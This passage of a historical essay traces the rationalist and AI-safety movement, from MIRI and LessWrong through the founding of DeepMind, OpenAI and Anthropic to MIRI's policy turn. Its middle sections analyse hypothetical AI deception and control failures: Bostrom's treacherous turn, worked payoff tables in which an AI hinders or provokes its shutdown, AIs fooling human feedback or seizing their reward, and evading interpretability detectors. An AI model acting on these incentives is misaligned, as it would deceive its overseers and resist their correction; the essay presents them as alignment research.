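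One of his best-known essays, "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), gave the community a way to talk about races. In its example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month. But the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everybody installs one, everybody earns $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. His own waste costs him $1, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, they earn nothing again, though nobody wanted this. Alexander thought much of what is wrong with the world has this structure, and rationalists came to see competition between AI companies in the same way.

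MIRI and CFAR were both in Berkeley, and people who had met online moved to the Bay Area and rented large "group houses" together. LessWrong's history gives the growth of this local community as one reason core members stopped posting around 2013. They could now talk in person, and MIRI had enough supporters by then for Yudkowsky to return to research.

Most readers never lived like this. In the 2013 survey, 80% had no in-person contact with the community and 6% had constant contact. AI was not yet the main concern of most readers either. When asked which catastrophe was most likely, 14% chose unfriendly AI, compared with 23% for engineered pandemics and 15% for environmental collapse. A small group of friends in Berkeley therefore had far more influence over what the movement did than you would guess from a survey of its readers.

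LessWrong, which once had more than 15,000 page views a day, reached its low point in 2016 and 2017. Users who voted down everything that certain opponents wrote had made the decline worse. Moderators began banning them in 2014, but at least one apparently came back under another name. In 2016 Anna Salamon of CFAR and others set out to revive the site. She argued that the community needed one place where people would read and answer each other, so that new arguments would build on earlier ones. Oliver Habryka's team opened a rebuilt version to the public in September 2017, and in 2018 added the AI Alignment Forum for technical research. That team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, the Berkeley non-profit that runs LessWrong.

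### Bostrom makes the worry respectable

Nick Bostrom had a better chance of persuading professors and billionaires than Yudkowsky, a self-taught blogger who had written a Harry Potter story. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the dangers that he, Yudkowsky and others had been discussing since the 1990s.

One of the book's most influential ideas is the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI has goals its makers wouldn't like and knows they will alter it if they find out. Its best plan is to behave well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. Both this AI and a safe one would pass every test. In Bayesian terms, a pass is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change the makers' estimate of which one they have.

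This is a powerful argument, but it assumes an AI that is good enough at deception never to get caught and still too weak to act. Real systems might well be clumsier at first, and their makers would catch some of them lying. That would give some warning, if the makers took it seriously.

Bostrom also discussed the possibility of a singleton, a single body powerful enough to make the world's most important decisions. If one careful project got far ahead of everyone else, it could have more time to work on safety. Several people who read such arguments concluded that they should run the careful project themselves.

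In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. The people he thanked for reading drafts of the post included Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

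In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico to bring AI researchers together with people who were worried about their work. According to the podcast episode *The Scouts*, the attendees included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. One speaker recalled that the two groups had mostly avoided talking before then and had thought each other crazy or reckless. Within a year Musk and Sutskever had helped start OpenAI.

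### Effective altruists and donors

The rationalists also gained supporters from a second movement, effective altruism. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. By 2020 the figure had fallen to 8%, as the newer movement found its own recruits. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* found that its respondents gave more money to MIRI than to any other charity except GiveWell's three recommendations, which fought poverty and disease. This wasn't a random sample either, and it may have overrepresented LessWrong readers, since the site was an obvious place to look for respondents.

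The 2013 LessWrong survey shows the same connection. About 29% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, and they gave an average of $800 a year to MIRI or CFAR, compared with $53 for other respondents. These averages are misleading because a few large donors gave nearly all the money, while at least three-quarters of all respondents gave the two organisations nothing.

In a 2013 paper, William MacAskill made the effective altruist case for getting rich, arguing that a banker who gives away a fortune can do more good than a charity worker. But the movement's most important donors were already rich when they became involved.

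Peter Thiel, MIRI's early patron, was the first of these donors. Jaan Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writing around 2009 and arranged to meet him. He became one of the main funders of work on existential risk and helped found both the Future of Life Institute and an institute in Cambridge. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research just after the Puerto Rico conference. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI about $4.4 million in Ethereum and gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of another cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million.

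Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave mostly through Open Philanthropy, which made some grants to MIRI. Its boldest early step in AI was a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, which came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's head. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was right to disclose these ties, which are about the clearest evidence there is that a small circle of people made these decisions.

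These donors didn't all want the same thing. Thiel later turned against the movement, and Musk now runs his own AI company. Their gifts show that they found something worth supporting at the time, but not that they agreed with Yudkowsky.

### DeepMind

The movement's first link to a major AI company was an introduction at a conference. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group insisting on solving friendliness first would lose the race.

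Sebastian Mallaby describes how the company was funded in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his biography of Hassabis. According to the summary in *Book Review*, a discussion of the biography on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, and Thiel invested. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis's talk in San Francisco that August, including how he walked deliberately to the podium, trying to control his nerves.

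Tallinn wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, though people sometimes include him in this founding story. His fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The introduction seems to have mattered because, for about two years, a friendly billionaire was very hard to replace. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Large companies then became interested, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, although Facebook had offered more.

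Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, which could slow down and check its work when the technology became dangerous. This plan was a version of the singleton idea, and it depended on nobody starting a rival team.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Musk and Altman started OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind in December 2015. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and lost to Google. He had also quarrelled with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. Mallaby writes that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard the company's plans, and then used that knowledge against it. This account is close to Hassabis's view, and Musk would no doubt describe the events differently.

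OpenAI's founders said they wanted AI to benefit everyone and no single company to control it. *Speedrun*, another podcast episode on this history, describes Musk, Altman and Amodei as each believing they could build AI safely before somebody else built it dangerously. Much of the fear of dangerous AI had come from rationalists, but many of them disliked how Musk and Altman acted on it. Within days of the launch, Alexander published an essay objecting that OpenAI's plan to share its research would help careless developers as much as careful ones.

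Several people who cared about alignment nevertheless went to work there. *What just happened?*, a 2026 history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, follows what they did. The most important case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works in three steps:

1. People look at pairs of outputs from an AI system and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second system learns from these choices to predict which outputs people will like.
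3. The first system trains to get high scores from the second.

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgements and no written definition of a backflip. This made sense as alignment research, because people often recognise what they want when they see it but can't write it down. But the method also made AI systems much more useful. OpenAI applied it to language models, and it became one of the main techniques behind ChatGPT.

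Amodei meanwhile pressed OpenAI to build much larger language models. According to *What just happened?*, he argued that safety researchers needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and he led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia chips. Christiano apparently opposed this strategy inside the company. Many colleagues doubted the plan would work, while others wanted to scale up more gradually, according to *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*.

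Amodei left OpenAI, and in 2021 he and his sister founded Anthropic with several colleagues, aiming to take safety more seriously. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Alexander wrote that most of the $580 million Anthropic raised next came from rationalists and effective altruists who were convinced by its talk of safety. The movement is much more directly connected to Anthropic than to DeepMind or OpenAI, because people in or around the movement founded Anthropic, funded it and took many of its jobs.

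*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* compares this history to that of the physicist Leo Szilard. He saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb, and urged his colleagues to keep quiet about it. Later he feared that Germany would build a bomb first and helped persuade the American government to start work on one, but Germany never came close to building one.

### Did the movement speed up AI?

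In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

Altman is a good witness to why he started OpenAI. He recalls that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). When so few people take an idea seriously, one persuasive writer can make a big difference. But Altman was also needling one of his company's harshest critics, and "than anyone else" is very hard to believe. Geoffrey Hinton and his students in Toronto, including Sutskever, didn't need Yudkowsky to show in 2012 that large neural networks could beat every other method at recognising images.

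Some rationalists largely accept the charge. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying he thinks rationalists and effective altruists played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world without any of the three, though he was quite uncertain about this. Tyler Cowen, the economist who quoted him, agreed that the movement had been influential and thought it deserved respect for that.

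Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) tells much the same history as a story of hypocrisy, and calls people who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. This is fair to some of them but unfair to Yudkowsky, who never ran an AI company and had been saying since the 2000s that nobody was ready to build superintelligence. Musk and Altman adopted his claim that AI was dangerous but ignored his claim that they didn't know how to make it safe.

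Helping DeepMind did not necessarily make AI arrive sooner. If Thiel had said no and DeepMind had needed another year to find money, the company would have lost a year, but the whole field would have lost less because researchers at Toronto, Google and elsewhere would have carried on. Something like ChatGPT was probably coming anyway. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were among the bidders when Hinton and two students auctioned their tiny company in December 2012, and Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

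Christiano has made a subtler argument, based on what AI researchers call an overhang. If researchers hold back while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever finally starts can make a huge jump at once, before anybody has had time to adapt. He thought that investing more in language models early on would use up the easy improvements and slow progress later. He also argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT, because ordinary training on examples of good conversation would have had a very similar effect.

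*What just happened?* disputes both claims. On RLHF, it cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. This is good evidence that RLHF made models far more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse ChatGPT.

The reply on overhangs is stronger. Progress usually builds on earlier progress, so starting sooner normally means getting further. An overhang argument works only if some other limit will hold progress back later, and safety researchers found reasons to loosen nearly every limit, including money, algorithms, public awareness and visas for foreign scientists. Chips were the last limit left, but ChatGPT's success brought in enormous sums to make more of them.

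The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is probably the best evidence for acceleration. Anthropic had already built a similar product and kept it private. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release first. If this is right, the commercial race was set off by rivalry between two companies founded out of fear of such a race, and that rivalry probably sped up AI development at least a little. Without the two companies, Google might have kept its own chatbots in the laboratory for longer, though nobody knows whether for another six months or several years.

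Defenders of the movement say that anyone who blames it for the companies must also credit it with the rest of what it started, including most early alignment research and a public record of warnings that politicians could turn to when they began to worry. Safety-minded people at the top of the leading companies may also be better than the alternatives. All of this could be true even if the movement sped up AI a great deal. To weigh these benefits against the acceleration, you would need to know how many years the movement brought AI forward, how much safer the leading companies are than the ones that would have taken their place, and what people would have done with the extra time. We can't check any of these estimates against a history without the movement, and they are prone to my-side bias because many of the people making them took the jobs or gave the money. The movement probably brought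 AI forward somewhat, but a confident figure in either direction would be a guess.

The ties clearly affected how the movement treated the companies. Before ChatGPT came out, Alexander wrote *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmentalists going to the same parties, with Greta Thunberg perhaps getting bored and becoming a coal baron. He thought AI safety worked like this, but he still advised against a fight. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those capable of shame, and might mean that Facebook built superintelligence in 2044 instead of OpenAI in 2040. The companies also paid for good safety research, he added, and might stop.

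He admitted that the dates were made up, and that thirty extra years would make a difference. Others avoided the question. While preparing *What just happened?*, the former OpenAI researcher looked up an old post asking why the alignment community didn't criticise OpenAI more, and discovered their own downvote, the strongest the site allowed, cast for fear that the post would alienate the company.

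## 2013 to 2022: MIRI's mathematical research and why it was given up

MIRI worked on mathematics while people it had influenced were starting AI companies. It began full-time technical research in 2013, and in 2014 it published its first research agenda, on what it called agent foundations. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. MIRI wanted to know what it would mean for a very capable agent to reason well and to have the goals its makers intended.

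Textbook theories mostly describe an agent like a chess player who sits outside the board and never has to think about how chess players work. A real AI is a program running on a computer inside the world it reasons about. It is much smaller than that world, so it can't model the whole of it, and it may have to predict its own behaviour or design its own replacement. MIRI called this situation embedded agency and thought existing theory handled it badly.

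MIRI chose not to study existing AI systems because it thought a human-level AI built like the systems of the time would still be too opaque to align, even if people made those systems much more reliable. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, its executive director, described the aim of its research as "deconfusion". As a ten-year-old he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. No experiment could have helped him, because he needed better concepts, which mathematicians had taken centuries to develop. He thought people were similarly confused about words such as "optimisation" and "alignment".

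MIRI didn't think people could learn about superintelligence by trial and error, even though practice often comes before theory. Engineers, for example, built steam engines for about a century before anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

### The shutdown problem

Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, as Omohundro had argued in 2008. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could design an AI without this reason. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they studied the simplest correction, a shutdown button.

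One obvious solution is to penalise the AI for deceiving its programmers. But an AI that still gains from misleading them will look for some way of doing so that doesn't meet their definition of deception. The authors compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an AI that had no reason to resist in the first place, and they set five conditions:

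1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an AI that runs a factory scores 100 points if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. It can hinder them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes some effort, so the AI scores only 95 if it then keeps working. Its best action depends on how many points it gets for shutting down:

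| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hinder the programmers | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The figure of 85.5, for example, is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0. If shutting down is worth nothing, the AI does best by hindering its programmers. If it's worth 200 points, the AI does best by provoking them into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. If it's worth 100, the AI does best by leaving the button alone. Any value from about 89 to 101 would have the same effect, but the range shrinks towards 100 as tampering loses the AI fewer points.

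The trouble is that the right number keeps changing. If the factory wins an order that makes working worth 1,000 points, 100 points for shutting down is suddenly far too few. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which adjusts the payment automatically. In the version that the paper analyses, an AI that has taken action a and then sees someone press the button gets its ordinary score for shutting down plus

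f(a) = E[normal score | button not pressed, a] − E[shutdown score | button pressed, a]

where E means the expected value. The first term pays the AI whatever it would have expected to score if nobody had pressed the button. The second takes away what it expects to score for shutting down. It now expects the same total either way, so it won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance of a press. It also still shuts down when someone presses the button, because by then f(a) is fixed and only the shutdown score is left to maximise.

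This fails the fourth condition completely. Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would take effort that lowers the AI's score by 1 point. If the machinery doesn't respond, a shutdown will end in a disaster worth minus a million points. But the disaster also lowers the expected shutdown score by a million, so f(a) goes up by a million to compensate. The AI therefore scores a point higher if it skips this work.

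The method also gives the AI a reason to press its own button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score with the button unpressed is 10. Since f(a) gives the AI that same score after tails, it builds the arm. A more powerful AI without access to its button could arrange to do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would switch it off.

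Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also pointed out that nobody had properly defined "shut down". For example, an AI constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every crane at once.

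Other researchers have since made progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the conditions, with an extension to cover the condition about building other machines. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues for building AIs that want to be shut down, and argues that designers can stop them from manipulating people into shutting them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an AI about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to ask people to switch it off. The problem now looks less hopeless than it did in 2015, but developers would still have to get a goal that works on paper into a real system.

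### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known mathematical result is about uncertainty over mathematical facts. A sensible person would say there is a 10% chance that a particular digit of pi, far beyond any yet calculated, is a 7. Standard probability theory allows only 0% or 100%, because mathematics already settles the digit and the theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what it believes. A real AI will often have to guess the results of calculations it has no time to finish, including calculations about itself. Nobody had a good general account of which guesses are reasonable.

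*Logical Induction* (2016) offers a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* by imagining a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, and a price of 10 cents means it thinks the statement is 10% likely to be true. Traders buy or sell at those prices. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

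Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents a share as it moves through the digits of pi. A trader can sell it one share a day. About one share in ten will cost the trader a dollar, so the trader makes an average of 20 cents a share. The rule forbids a trader from doing this forever, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. If some fast program could spot a pattern in the digits, traders would bet on the pattern and the prices would have to reflect it.

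The researchers also proved that a computer can do this. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and looks for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. A theorem in topology guarantees that such prices exist.

This one rule implies that a logical inductor learns to assign high probabilities to whole families of true statements long before anyone proves them one by one. It also implies that the inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs, which matters for an AI that has to make plans and stick to them.

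But the algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it may be badly wrong about any particular question for an arbitrarily long time. It also doesn't address what an AI should want or settle how it should act. *Logical Induction* describes the theory as a first step and compares it with Ray Solomonoff's account of ideal prediction, which no computer can run. Soares agreed that people building AI had no use for the theory. He was understandably excited that one now existed where there had been none, but MIRI was still a very long way from a safe machine.

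### Open Philanthropy's verdict and its money

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether any of MIRI's research was worth funding. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for review, including an early version of logical induction. Eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

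The reviewers thought most of the work was difficult but unimpressive. They compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. But they praised a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer-checked proofs as something few computer scientists could have written. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but it meant the review could hardly count in MIRI's favour.

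The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within twenty years. This was the most important criticism, because companies have since built every leading AI system with deep learning.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail, and thought the field needed some people who concentrated on how standard methods could fail. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream researchers off the subject, and said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

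The grants then grew quickly. In October 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) says this was largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. A grant that MIRI (2019) announced as $2,112,500 over two years was increased to $2,652,500 that November (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). The largest grant, $7,703,750 over two years, came in 2020. Together with the remaining 2019 money, it was enough for roughly 60% of the budgets that MIRI (2020) expected for 2020 and 2021. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, but MIRI's *April 2020 newsletter* (2020) says that Open Philanthropy ended the partnership and other funders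 replaced him.

Open Philanthropy gave these sums without being convinced by MIRI's case. In 2017 it was still sceptical that the research was valuable, but thought there was a small chance that it would turn out to be extremely valuable. In 2019 it saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. By then outsiders could see very little of the new work.

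### Secret research and its failure

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, this time with software. Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors through a huge number of small adjustments. This produces systems that work without anyone understanding how. MIRI hoped to find another general way to build powerful AI, one that people could understand from the start.

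In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that an insight about alignment might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, and thought it was hard to tell in advance which insights would. Interval arithmetic is harmless in this respect, because it keeps track of rounding errors and doesn't make computers faster, but probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares wrote that researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything.

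Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-finished ideas. He compared MIRI's notes to those of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with his intuitions about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. He admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. It was strange for MIRI to give up such criticism, since Yudkowsky had spent years teaching people how easily they fool themselves when their ideas aren't tested.

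Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the new research had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, and outsiders couldn't tell either. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon human-level AI might arrive.

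Soares was writing about the research begun in 2017, though people often take his statement as the end of agent foundations. Some agent foundations work continued until MIRI's 2024 strategy put policy first. In 2020, for instance, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis you have considered. But MIRI's leaders had given up the approach they thought most likely to work in time, and they were just as pessimistic about everyone else's.

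### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong, as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but he meant nearly everything else in the post. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment and that people should still work to improve its odds of survival.

He measured dignity by the logarithm of those odds, with each doubling adding one unit. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to 0.2% therefore adds about one unit. Raising it from 33% to 50% also adds about one unit, though it saves more than 160 times as many lives in expectation. Ranking plans by dignity gives the same order as ranking them by chance of survival. The difference is mostly in how it feels, because someone who thinks the situation is desperate can still see a small improvement as an achievement.

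Yudkowsky also warned people not to do anything unethical out of desperation, and not to base their plans on a comforting assumption that was probably false. Some readers said the post had made them decide to work on alignment, while others found it depressing and thought it would make people give up. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one of the replies, accepts for the sake of argument that the situation is as bad as he thought but rejects his framing as demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win you the game.

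### *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky set out his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points. He would have accepted an AI that could do what was needed with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he thought they would have to manage without the textbook and would get only one try.

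They also had a deadline, because he expected that about two years after one group had AI capable of destroying the world, five others would have it too. A careful group therefore couldn't just build something weak and safe. He wrote that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. The leading group would need to carry out what he called a pivotal act, a very large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips AI companies use for training. He said he didn't advocate this and used it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

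An AI that can destroy every GPU on Earth, probably with tiny machines of its own design, can also kill everyone. Yudkowsky didn't believe anybody would find a pivotal act weak enough to be safe, because people could already do anything that didn't require a dangerous AI.

So people would have to align a very powerful AI, and he argued that training can't do it reliably. You can only train an AI on tasks where its mistakes won't kill you, and then you have to hope that its good behaviour carries over to tasks where they would. As a warning, he pointed to evolution, which selected people only for leaving descendants. People still invented contraception once they were clever enough. He thought something similar was likely to happen with AI, because failed predictions would correct an AI's false beliefs but nothing comparable would correct its goals. An AI with the wrong goal could still pass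 every test, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Training an AI on human feedback has a related weakness. If people reward the answers they like, an AI gets the most reward by giving those answers, including false ones that fool people. A powerful enough AI could get even more by taking control of the reward itself.

At the time, people could look at the billions of numbers inside the AI but couldn't tell from them whether it was planning to kill anyone. If they trained the AI until their detector stopped finding bad thoughts, they would partly be training it to have bad thoughts that the detector missed.

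Yudkowsky also cited as evidence MIRI's failed attempt to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people switch it off without trying to get switched off. He now thought that corrigibility goes against the whole way goal-directed reasoning works. He compared training an AI to be corrigible to training a system on arithmetic until it understands addition, and then trying to make it believe that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to give that answer in training, but the change probably wouldn't last when it met new problems.

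His last main point was that nobody had a plan.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center, answered later that month in a LessWrong post, "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, that there might be no clear warning everyone accepted, and that the world could easily respond badly even if there was one. He also agreed that much alignment research didn't deal with the hard parts of the problem.

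He accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky kept confusing this with the claim that they can't learn much beforehand. Researchers can make weaker systems fail on purpose and test their solutions. In his view, the lack of a second chance makes the science only somewhat harder, but it makes it much harder to get institutions to behave responsibly, since nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system.

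Yudkowsky and Christiano also still disagreed about I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's examples, an AI suddenly overpowered everyone with nanotechnology. Christiano expected weaker AIs to transform research before any AI could do that. He argued that companies constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so an AI that hid its abilities would tend to lose out to one that showed them. People would then have useful AI helping them with alignment before they faced AI that could defeat them.

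He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, because AI developers, like breeders, can deliberately select for friendliness. He thought people who had been bred for friendliness and obedience all along would quite likely be friendly and obedient at their present level of intelligence, though they might not be if they were far more intelligent. He's right that developers have much more control than evolution had. But breeders select for behaviour they can see, and Yudkowsky was most worried about an AI that behaves well because it knows someone is watching.

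Christiano also thought people could check much of what an AI produced, because in most fields it's far easier to recognise a good solution than to find one. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs, but less clearly true of a plan whose effects will unfold over years in a world the AI understands better than the people checking its work.

In reply to the argument from MIRI's failure, he said that very few people had worked on alignment and that MIRI would probably have failed at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. Its failure to find a formula for corrigibility was therefore not much evidence that none exists. This seems right, and the later work on the shutdown problem supports it. A small group's failure to solve a new problem in a few years shows that the problem isn't easy, but not that it is nearly impossible.

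Christiano rejected the pivotal act altogether. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by speeding up safety research, by demonstrating the risks convincingly, and by doing so much useful work that a rogue AI would have fewer easy opportunities to grow. He also pointed out that a company powerful enough to destroy everyone's chips could dictate anything else to the world, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Preferring a pivotal act would require extreme confidence that ordinary politics couldn't work.

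*AGI Ruin* had mentioned that halting progress in both AI hardware and software worldwide would also remove the deadline. Yudkowsky didn't treat this as a realistic option in 2022, but the following year MIRI began asking governments for it.

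## 2023 to mid-2025: MIRI turns from research to policy

By 2022 MIRI's leaders had lost hope of solving alignment in time and didn't expect politicians to listen to them. ChatGPT made politicians seem more likely to listen. Millions of people could now talk to an AI that wrote essays and code, and in March 2023 OpenAI released a much better model, GPT-4.

The first large public appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories also wanted governments to make companies liable for harm from AI and to spend more on safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that theletter didn't seek a ban on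 all AI research or on products already on the market. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but none of the leading companies paused.

### The TIME article

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he hadn't signed the letter. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but believed they were asking for far too little. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

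He proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. He might have allowed an exception for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters at all.

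To enforce the agreement, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

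Stewart (2024) told MIRI's supporters in *April 2024 Newsletter* that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Many readers remembered only the airstrikes. Futurism used its own phrase, "by any means necessary", to describe how Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down.

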